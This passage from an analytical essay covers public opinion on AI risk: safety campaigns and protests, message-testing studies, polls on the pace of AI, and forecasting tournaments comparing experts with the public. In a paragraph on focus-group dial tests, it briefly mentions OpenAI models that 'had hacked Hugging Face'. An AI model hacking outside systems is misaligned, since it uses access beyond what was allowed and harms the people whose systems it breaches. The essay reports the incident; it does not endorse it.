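In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second, shorter appeal, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, but also Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

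Unlike the 2023 letter, the 2025 statement called for the public's consent. Scientists would judge whether superintelligence was safe, the public would judge whether to go ahead, and both would have to approve. This fits the distinction between questions of fact and questions of value better than expert control does. But the statement did not define "strong public buy-in", which could mean a majority in one country's opinion poll or the agreement of most of the world's governments. A demanding standard might also block a system that was safe and could save many lives.

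Safety groups also began to pay for publicity. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the British group ControlAI got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, but 1.6 million for one video it paid another creator to make.

Getting people onto the streets was harder. In February 2026 about 300 people marched past technology companies' offices in London. *One year of PauseAI UK* calls it the largest protest ever held purely about the risks of AI. PauseAI organised it with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with harms that AI already causes. In March a protest outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco drew somewhere between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, put the turnout at that September rally at about two dozen.

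A broader coalition called Irreplaceable, founded that summer by climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and unions, organised a national walkout on 20 October. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reported rallies across 50 cities and college campuses, though only about two dozen people came to OpenAI's office. Some carried signs about data centres and water.

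The walkout partly tests Leicht's predictions. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners such as the Women's March, the Sunrise Movement and National Nurses United, and its complaints include lost jobs, surveillance and damage to the climate. The coalition leaned left and had many causes, as he had feared, but extinction had not dropped out of its message. The campaign demanded a freeze on AI and quoted warnings from employees and chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI. It is hard to dismiss the public as ignorant when it repeats the experts' own warnings, at least on that point.

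According to the same page, experts called a nuclear freeze naive in 1982, but then a million people filled Central Park and "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". This oversimplifies the result. The freeze never became law, and the United States put new missiles in Europe in 1983. The treaty that removed them came in 1987, after the Soviet leadership had changed. The protesters may well have pushed Ronald Reagan toward negotiating, but nobody can say by how much.

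Opponents accused the protesters of being a front, as Leicht had predicted. Eastman (2026) put the word "protests" in quotation marks in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, published on a conservative blog. The investor Marc Andreessen had dismissed warnings about AI as "propaganda" paid for by "unaccountable dark money". The accusation would have done the damage Leicht feared only if politicians believed it.

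### Attacks by individuals

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a reported threat from an activist linked to the group Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters. He had written about the risk of extinction from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages over about two years in PauseAI's public chat forum. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

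Someone who already distrusted mass campaigns could see the attack as proof that telling everyone they may soon die will push a few of them to violence. Transformer argued instead that political organising gives frightened people a better outlet. It pointed out that decades of climate campaigning had not led to the violence against oil executives one might expect if warnings of catastrophe reliably radicalised people.

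People can fear that public warnings will lead to violence without having a low opinion of the public. If one listener in ten million would attack somebody, a warning that reaches 300 million people will reach about thirty attackers, however sensible the rest are. But this applies to anyone who issues a warning, including Altman, who wrote in September 2026 that people could lose control of the future to AI. The comparison with climate campaigning is also only one case. The man arrested in April had already found a campaign group's forum, so having an outlet nearby does not always prevent violence.

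Campaign groups can at least control what their own staff say. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, parted with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, after about two weeks. Clips had surfaced of him saying on a podcast that the proper reaction to the AI race was to go to the labs and "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want the labs shut. PauseAI forbids its members from breaking the law, even peacefully.

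### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

One version of the harm premise is that warnings of extinction distract people from the harms AI already does, such as biased decisions and faked pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

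Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with short opening texts. One group read about catastrophe, another about present harms and the third about AI's benefits, while a control group read no headlines. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely each harm was and how large its impact would be.

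Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about present harms. The best evidence that they distract from those harms came from the second experiment, where ratings of the harms' impact fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, narrowly missing statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. In the third experiment, which was larger, the same rating rose slightly, but the rise could easily be chance. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause present harms than catastrophes.

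That is good evidence against the simplest form of the worry. But a participant can rate two dangers nine out of ten without choosing between them, while a legislature that spends a month on one has a month less for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, similarly notes that the result leaves open whether talk of extinction affects funding, institutions' agendas and regulators' attention. The experiments also measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines, so they provide little evidence about the effect of years of coverage.

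### Which messages move people to act

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked which messages about AI would get people to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and tested them on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. A typical respondent saw each message about three times.

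Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and those about extinction came last. Most demographic groups ranked extinction last or second to last, though 18-to-24-year-olds ranked it fourth of six.

The method forces people to choose between messages, which prevents them from rating everything highly. But it gives only relative scores, so a message that comes last can still persuade somebody. The test also did not require anyone to act. Three messages are a small sample of what a campaigner could say on a theme, and one badly received message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health.

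A larger British trial had similar results. Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, a funding proposal from Social Change Lab, describes a "mobilization gap" between the many people who worry about AI and the few who do anything. In 2026 the group published a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms and then reported how willing they were to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses scored 58 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. The same theme performed worst in both the British and American studies. Their top themes differed, but the American test had no environmental theme, so the results do not really conflict.

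These results give campaigners a way to win support, but they also strengthen Leicht's warning about losing control of the message. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that laws passed to protect children or workers will also reduce the risk of catastrophe, as compulsory safety tests and outside audits might. They admit that a campaign could stop at an age limit for chatbots, which would not reduce that risk.

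Their explanation of why extinction does badly is less well supported than the ranking. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and ignore dangers unlike anything in their own lives, but they concede that they have no direct evidence of this for AI. They also say that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the message. Although they want the public to take part, this judgement of the public is harsher than anything in Leicht's essay.

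A small survey at Harvard gives some reason to doubt it. Kestin and Soares (2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*) questioned people before and after an hour-long event about Soares's book, where he gave a short talk and answered counterarguments and questions. Among the 89 people who responded both times, the average estimated chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or something similarly severe rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

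The newcomers could engage with the argument. But they had chosen to spend an evening on it, about half the audience did not complete both surveys, and Soares was studying the effect of his own talk. The newcomers also gained the most confidence in their estimates. They may have learned something the experts already knew, or a persuasive speaker may have most influenced the people least able to spot a weak argument. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show which explanation is right.

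## Polls on AI and the charge that the public is misinformed

Opponents of AI regulation also appeal to public ignorance, arguing that legislators should hold back because alarmed voters who know little about AI will push them into passing bad laws. These opponents rarely ask for a small group to take control, but if legislators hold back, a few companies will continue to decide what to build. Surveys give the opponents some support, because many people misunderstand how chatbots work, and the share who want to stop AI depends heavily on how the pollster asks.

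### The technopanic argument

Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley make the argument at length in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (2024). By "technopanic" they mean "intense public, political, and academic responses" to new media or technologies. They argue that apocalyptic writing about AI terrifies the public and policymakers, and that policymakers then adopt rules that prevent useful inventions.

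They put much of the blame on the news media. In February 2023 a New York Times columnist described a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Microsoft's chief technology officer said the company would normally just fix such a fault and apologise to the customer, but this one became one of the newspaper's most-read stories. By June, Time was promoting a cover story on AI with the words "THE END OF HUMANITY".

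Weiss-Blatt and colleagues concede that AI can pose real threats and that many of its critics are levelheaded. Their examples of extreme proposals include a 2023 essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an end to all large training runs and said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. It is reasonable to worry about what a frightened legislature might do with such advice.

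But their definition covers intense responses to real dangers as well as imaginary ones, so calling something a technopanic doesn't show the fear is mistaken. The people they quote are mostly researchers and columnists, so they are in effect accusing one part of the elite of frightening everyone else. They also think talk of extinction draws attention away from other risks, but Hoes and Gilardi found little sign of this in readers' concerns.

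President Trump went further on 14 September 2026, two days after Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. He posted that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a hoax, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He compared these fears to warnings about climate change, which he has also dismissed (RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster': Trump rejects AI danger warnings* (2026) has the post). But a hoax is a deliberate deception, so the word doesn't fit people who sincerely warn of a danger, even if they turn out to be wrong.

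Trump also wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". That is close to guardianship by one man, though voters had elected him. His other main argument, that regulation would let China overtake the United States, does not depend on the public being ignorant.

### Distrust as a communications problem

Some people in and around the industry accept that the public dislikes AI but blame the way companies talk about it. Fortune's *Silicon Valley's tone-deaf take on the AI backlash will matter in 2026* (2025) reported that the investor Sebastian Caliri wrote in December 2025 that Silicon Valley needed a better story. He also took people's troubles seriously, noting that those who can't afford a house don't care about competition with China. In Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026), a professor of corporate communication predicted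 that the first company to master messaging would win.

*Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody's So Mad About AI* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a 6,500-word essay on AI's benefits that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published that August. Zuckerberg was surprised that many of the people developing AI were "so filled with doom" when they discussed it.

This explanation resembles the deficit model, with advertising in place of science lessons, and there is little evidence for it. 凤凰网's *美国年轻人为何越来越讨厌AI？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wired article, reports that the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, tested different messages about AI and found that none clearly changed people's views of its effect on society.

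Campaigners for regulation have had more encouraging results, but from a weaker test. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious held focus groups in which conservatives and liberals used dials to register their reactions to messages as they heard them. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one story in favour of safety rules appealed to men and women on both sides. The story began with present problems such as lost jobs, moved on to the OpenAI models that had hacked Hugging Face, and ended with catastrophe. The dials recorded immediate reactions, so the test doesn't show that anybody changed their mind.

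Amodei, whom some investors and officials blamed for frightening people, rejected the communications explanation. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, he called the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust" going back decades. He thought actually curing cancer would help, but a marketing campaign would not. Amodei is right that promises are easy to make, but a cure for cancer would not answer people who object to losing their jobs or to the risk that Amodei himself warns about.

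### Five polls on the pace of AI

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from that year, with margins of error from 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points.

| Pollster and dates | Sample | What the pollster asked | Too fast, slow down or stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Whether the use of AI "is moving too quickly, too slowly, or at about the right pace" | 59% |
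| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Whether AI companies should "stop development", "slow down development", keep the current pace or speed up | 55% |
| Quinnipiac University, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Whether AI companies should stop or slow down "developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster | 77% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Whether AI is "developing too fast, not developing fast enough", or about right | 64% |
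| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" | 71% |

CBS and Quinnipiac polls taken about a week apart offered nearly the same four answers, yet their results differ by 22 points, far more than sampling error can explain. Unlike the CBS question, Quinnipiac's mentioned safety and gave the slowdown an end point.

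The answers vary even more on stopping AI altogether. In the CBS poll, 12 per cent wanted companies to stop development, compared with 30 per cent in Quinnipiac's. In a Blue Rose Research survey of just over 2,000 Americans, reported in *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026), 58 per cent said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing. Quoting only one of these figures as the share of Americans who want to stop AI is misleading.

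Poll results also depend on whether people are offered a middle answer. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in February and March 2026, 57 per cent said AI's costs outweighed its benefits and 34 per cent said the opposite, according to The Washington Times (2026). In February the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, let people say that AI's effect on society would be equally good and bad. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31 per cent chose that answer, while 40 per cent expected a negative effect and 16 per cent a positive one.

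The critics are right that wording affects poll results, but the share of people who wanted AI to move faster stayed between 1 and 8 per cent across the five polls that Hendrix collected. Pew, which surveyed 5,119 adults and offered "not sure" as an answer, found that 2 per cent thought AI was advancing too slowly and 63 per cent too quickly.

Answers to the same question have also been fairly steady over time. Since 2021 Pew has asked Americans how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel (Pew Research Center 2026). The share who were more concerned than excited was 37 per cent in 2021 and 38 per cent in 2022, rose to 52 per cent in 2023, and has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since. The latest figure comes from a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park 2026).

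If warnings from company leaders were the main cause of the worry, the figure should have kept rising as the warnings grew louder. The technopanic argument fits the jump in 2023 better, since that was the year of the Bing conversation and the Time cover. But many people also first used ChatGPT that year, so the survey can't show which of these caused the jump. Although the total stayed steady, concern among adults under 30 rose from 42 to 55 per cent between 2023 and 2026, while it fell from 59 to 47 per cent among those aged 50 to 64.

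Trump's posts do not seem to have persuaded most of his own party. In the CBS poll, which began two days after the posts, 41 per cent of Republicans wanted companies to slow down or stop. In the AP-NORC and Economist polls over the next three weeks, 54 and 59 per cent of Republicans said AI was moving too fast. These views were much more common among Democrats in every poll that reported results by party, with a gap of up to 27 points, so AI is becoming the partisan issue that many safety advocates feared.

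### What people know about AI

The public has a poor understanding of how AI works. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) reanalysed an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research. When asked what happens when someone asks a tool like ChatGPT a question, 45 per cent thought that it finds the exact answer in a database, and 21 per cent thought that it follows a prewritten script. Both beliefs are wrong, since ChatGPT predicts its answer word by word.

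People know more about how AI fails. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,519 American adults in October 2025. About 74 per cent agreed that AI can be wrong even when it gives a definite answer, and 68 per cent rejected the idea that an AI connected to the internet never makes things up. Over half said they had seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real. Few people seem to get their idea of AI from films. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Pew asked what technology first came to mind, about three in ten people named chatbots and 8 per cent named robots or science fiction.

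Some common mistakes about AI should make people less worried, though the critics usually assume that an ignorant public must be too worried. Someone who thinks a chatbot reads from a script has no reason to fear that it will deceive its makers. About 42 per cent of the people Eom and colleagues surveyed agreed that AI systems that generate text or images can only do what humans tell them to do. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under half of adults correctly judged AI's ability to deceive people, and fewer correctly judged its ability to resist being shut down.

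There is only weak evidence that knowing more about AI goes with less worry, at least among lay people. Eom and colleagues found that 48 per cent of people with a high school education or less thought AI very or extremely risky for society, the same share as among people with a four-year degree. Graduates saw more benefit in AI, and 61 per cent of them supported industry funding for AI research, compared with 39 per cent of the least educated group. Education seems to make people more favourable to AI without making them think it safer.

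But education is a poor measure of knowledge about AI, since a degree in history doesn't teach how a language model works. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions on AI, tested that knowledge directly and found that high scorers were more likely than others to consider the risks of highly advanced AI a good reason not to develop it. That result is partly circular, because at least two of the questions were about AI's dangerous abilities, and a worried person who guessed that AI can do alarming things would have scored well on those.

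Experience with AI does not reliably reassure people. Pew found that adults under 50 were about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, yet 48 per cent of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37 per cent of those aged 50 and over. Young people may worry more because they are starting careers, not because they use chatbots. To find out whether knowledge reduces worry, researchers would have to teach some people about AI, leave others alone and compare the two groups.

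### Experts and the public on the same questions

People who work on AI are much less worried than the public, which is better evidence for the critics. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, put the same questions to 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and to 1,013 AI experts between August and October. They drew the experts from lists of authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences.

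| View | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will improve how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| They want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 57% | 55% |
| They worry more about too little regulation than too much | 56% | About 60% |
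| They have little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |
| They have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 53% | 62% |

AI experts are much more optimistic than the public about how much good AI will do, but they are about as likely to worry that the government will regulate it too little. Anyone who cites the experts' optimism as a reason not to regulate has to explain why most of them also feared that regulation would be too weak.

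It is also unclear how much of the experts' optimism comes from knowledge. People with careers in AI have good reason to expect to benefit from it, and the field attracts those who already like the technology. The mix of men and women also matters, as it did in earlier studies of risk. Among the experts, 63 per cent of men but only 36 per cent of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. If half of the experts had been women, the overall share would have been about 50 per cent instead of 56, still nearly three times the public's figure.

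The experts were sometimes gloomier than the public. For example, 62 per cent of experts expected AI to reduce the number of truck drivers, compared with 33 per cent of the public. Nobody can yet check a forecast about jobs in the 2040s, so the comparison does not show which group is right. It is also more than two years old. By June 2026, 71 per cent of the public expected fewer jobs, but Pew has not published a new survey of experts to compare with that figure.

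Philipp Brauner and colleagues in Germany found a similar gap when they asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to judge 71 statements about what AI might do, from improving health care to fighting wars. The experts thought the developments more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did. By the researchers' calculations, risk counted about half as much as benefit in the public's overall opinion of a development, but only a third as much in the experts'. That difference is partly one of values, and more information about AI would not necessarily remove it.

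Americans are more worried about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries where Pew asked in 2025 (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026, *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*). Half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with a median of 34 per cent across all 25 countries and 16 per cent in South Korea. Ignorance seems an unlikely explanation, since American companies build most of the leading models and Americans have had as much chance as anyone to try them.

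### What people want from AI

In September 2026, pollsters asked 1,502 registered voters who should decide the future of AI. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that voters of both parties chose the American public over Silicon Valley billionaires. The pollsters were working for a new group launched by Alex Bores, whose run for Congress the AI industry had opposed. A choice between the public and billionaires is easy, and it leaves out Congress, regulators and scientists.

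In the same poll, AI came last of 13 issues that voters cared about. People can have a settled opinion on AI and still care more about rent, but a politician who ignores that opinion may lose few votes, which is a serious weakness in using polls as a mandate. The five questions about pace also didn't mention any downsides of a slowdown, such as slower medical research or a smaller lead over China, so they don't show how many people would still want one despite them.

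Most people also doubt the government's ability to regulate AI. In an early 2026 survey of 1,330 adult citizens, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. At about the same time, Pew found that 67 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. People can want more regulation while doubting that the government would do it well, but these findings don't show whom they would accept as a regulator.

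Polls are better evidence of what people value than of whether AI is dangerous, which they can't establish because a majority can be wrong about a fact. Blue Rose Research asked about futures that AI developers describe as success, and most people disliked them. A world without work appealed to 20 per cent and put off 65 per cent. About two-thirds wanted humans to make all major decisions, and 59 per cent did not want to live in a world run by superintelligent AI. Teslo concludes that people are rejecting even AI that has gone right.

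That conclusion may be a little strong. Some respondents may have pictured a world without work as one without wages, and people are often bad at predicting how they would feel about a life they have never tried. But an AI researcher has no special knowledge of whether other people would be happy without jobs, so the premise that the public is ignorant does little to discredit the respondents' answers.

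Teslo also describes an interview with Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic. Lin did not think the public was misinformed. He expected AI to make nearly everyone permanently unemployable and said that people should be angry at him and everyone else developing it. He was not worried about facing that anger, because he lived in a bubble and would never meet those people.

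## Forecasting tests of experts and the public

Pew asked AI experts and the public about the next 20 years, but forecasting researchers mostly ask about events they can check within a few months or years. They ask for probabilities because words are too vague to score. In 1961, General David Gray helped prepare a report for President Kennedy that gave an invasion of Cuba by exiles a "fair chance" of success, by which Gray meant about three in ten. The invasion failed within days. According to *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Gray believed the imprecise wording had contributed to the blunder.

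### How a forecast is scored

The most common measure is the Brier score. The scorer counts an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, subtracts the forecast probability, squares the difference and averages the results over all questions. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

Suppose three of ten ferries run late one morning. Clara had given every ferry a 30 per cent chance of being late, so her score is:

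(3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) / 10 = 0.21

Clara gave every ferry a 30 per cent chance of being late. She was perfectly calibrated, since 30 per cent of them were late, but her forecasts didn't distinguish the late ferries from the others. Dan gave 80 per cent to the three that were late and 10 per cent to the rest, and scored 0.019. Eva was certain about every ferry and wrong about four of them. She scored 0.40, much worse than the 0.25 she would have scored by giving every ferry a 50 per cent chance.

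### Tetlock's experts and the superforecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years collecting forecasts from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported on about 82,000 probabilities they gave. Most questions had three possible answers, such as whether a country's growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same.

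The average expert was roughly as accurate as someone who gave all three answers an equal chance. About 15 per cent of the events that experts called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they called certain did not happen.

People often cite this as proof that experts predict no better than the man in the street, but Tetlock did not test the man in the street. He compared the experts with four other kinds of forecaster:

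- Berkeley undergraduates who had read a short briefing did clearly worse than the experts.
- Experts answering questions outside their own field did about as well as the specialists.
- Simple rules, such as assuming that a recent trend would continue, did better than the experts.
- Formal statistical models did best.

So knowing something about politics helped forecasters a good deal, but knowing a great deal about one country added little. This gives the comparison premise some support when experts are compared with people who know almost nothing, but much less when they are compared with well-read outsiders.

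From 2011 to 2015 the research agency of the American intelligence services paid five university teams to compete in four large forecasting tournaments. Tetlock helped lead one of the teams, which recruited thousands of volunteers. The team called the most accurate 2 per cent each year superforecasters, and they mostly stayed accurate in later years. Few were professional experts on the countries they were asked about.

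Admirers often say that these volunteers did 30 per cent better than intelligence analysts with access to classified information. The analysts' forecasts came from an internal prediction market, and it is unclear how well its traders represented the government's real experts. The result still casts doubt on the idea that secret information guarantees better judgement, but it doesn't show that amateurs beat the best-informed specialists.

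### Forecasts of the pandemic and of social change

The best direct test of experts against ordinary people comes from the first British lockdown. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast*, questioned 140 British experts and 2,086 lay people in April 2020 about how the COVID-19 pandemic would stand at the end of the year. They also looked separately at the lay people who did best on a test of skill with numbers. These are the median forecasts:

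| Forecast for 31 December 2020 | Outcome | Experts | Most numerate lay people | All lay people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the UK | 75,346 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| Infections in the UK | About 6.4 million | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 30 | 40 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.6 | 10 | 30 | 50 |

The experts were more accurate on all four questions. Their lead was small on deaths, where the typical expert was wrong by a factor of 2.5 and the typical lay person by a factor of 3.8. It was much larger on infections, where the factors were 3.2 and 25.5. Lay people greatly overestimated how deadly the virus was to those who caught it, but they still expected too few deaths overall because they greatly underestimated how many people would catch it. Officials who feared that the public would overreact to the pandemic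 might have had more reason to worry that it would underreact.

Each person also gave a range that they thought had a 75 per cent chance of containing the answer. A well-calibrated person's ranges would contain about three of the four answers. The experts' ranges contained 1.8 on average and the lay people's 0.5, so both groups were overconfident, and the lay people were much more so.

The experts had volunteered through social media, and they included 65 statisticians but only 19 epidemiologists. Government advisers might have done better. But 18 American specialists in modelling infectious disease also did badly that March when they forecast the number of reported cases less than two weeks ahead. The true figure, 139,061, was higher than 15 of the 18 had thought plausible.

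Practised amateurs competed more closely with the experts. Recchia and colleagues report that forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, seem to have beaten disease modellers on several questions about the pandemic. But the modellers were closer on the number of American deaths by the end of 2020. In May that year they expected 256,000 and the Metaculus forecasters expected 197,000, and the eventual count was about 380,000.

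The experts whom the public and officials hear from most may also be less reliable than other experts. Tetlock and his colleagues found that experts who more often advised policymakers or gave interviews were more overconfident. This may be because editors prefer confident people or because confident people seek out editors. A government that picks advisers by reputation may therefore not get well-calibrated ones.

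Experts did less well at forecasting social change. Igor Grossmann and colleagues published the results of two tournaments in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023. Teams of social scientists received past data on measures such as political polarisation, life satisfaction and racial bias in the United States, and forecast each one month by month for a year. In the first tournament 86 teams made 359 forecasts, and in the second, six months later, 120 teams made 546. On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than the combined forecast of 802 members of the public, or than simple statistical rules such as assuming that next month will look like the past average.

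Individual mistakes partly cancel out when a crowd's forecasts are combined, so the result doesn't mean that the typical member of the public matched the typical scientist. Scientists who had studied the subject did better than those who hadn't, and teams that used simpler models also did better. But a social scientist who claims to know how the public will react to an AI announcement is making the kind of forecast that social scientists did poorly on in this test.

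### The tournament on human extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It asked 89 experts and 80 superforecasters about dangers including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons, and could win money for accuracy and for persuading others.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that the median expert saw a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe by 2100, meaning an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a few years. The median superforecaster said 9 per cent. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates about extinction:

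| Chance of human extinction by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | College graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 6% | 1% | 5% |
| From AI | 3% | 0.38% | 2% |

The graduates' answers were close to the experts' at first, but they depended heavily on how the institute asked the question. In a follow-up survey, it showed graduates examples of unlikely events, such as the 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their median estimate for extinction from AI was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower than in the first survey. Neither number is a reliable measure of what the public believes. The experts and superforecasters did not answer the second version, so it is unclear how far their estimates would have moved. They would probably have moved less, because these groups had thought about the subject for longer and were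 more used to probabilities.

The experts were also an unusual group. About 42 per cent of them, but only 9 per cent of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and whose members have long worried about AI. About half the experts dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Experts willing to spend months debating extinction with strangers may also be more worried about it than colleagues who declined.

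Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had changed the other's views much after four months of discussion. Some participants partly blamed the format, which spread their attention over 59 questions and could leave them waiting more than a week for a reply. Even so, the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that well-informed people will agree about AI once they hear each other's reasons.

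### Which of the forecasts came true

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. The experts had given probabilities of 21 to 44 per cent to the results that AI achieved on three standard tests of language models, in mathematics, general knowledge and reading, while the superforecasters had given 7 to 20 per cent.

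The largest surprise was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians in the world. AI systems reached the gold medal standard in July 2025. Treated as a yes-or-no question about whether that would happen by then, the forecasts score as follows:

| Forecaster | Probability of gold | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95 |
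| Experts | 8.6% | (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84 |
| Coin toss | 50% | (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25 |

The experts and the superforecasters both did terribly. Their Brier scores were similar, but the experts had thought the result nearly four times as likely as the superforecasters had. A year later, several AI systems got every problem right, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

One bad score proves little, since events with a 2 per cent chance do sometimes happen. It is more worrying that all four forecasts were too low, but they all depended on how fast AI in general was improving, so they may reflect a single large mistake about that pace.

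The experts were more accurate on AI but were not better forecasters overall. On climate technology, they were even more over-optimistic than the superforecasters. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, about sixty times the actual amount. In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the generalists did, and they were more accurate only where progress was fast.

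Across all the questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, with a typical score that would have placed them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants. This strongly supports the comparison premise, at least for forecasts a few years ahead. But it supports practised generalists as much as specialists, so it isn't an argument for handing decisions to the people who build the technology.

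Individual experts and superforecasters were no more accurate than a rule that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median still did not beat the trend rule.

### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the institute began asking a standing panel questions about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including much-cited computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and employees of AI companies. According to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also take part. Many in the public group had been especially engaged in earlier research, so they may be better informed than most people, even though the institute weighted their answers to match the country.

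In the first three rounds, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71 per cent of comparisons and more in 21 per cent. The median expert thought AI would assist with 18 per cent of American working hours in 2030, compared with 10 per cent for the median member of the public. The experts expected AI to score 75 per cent by 2030 on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, and the public expected 50 per cent.

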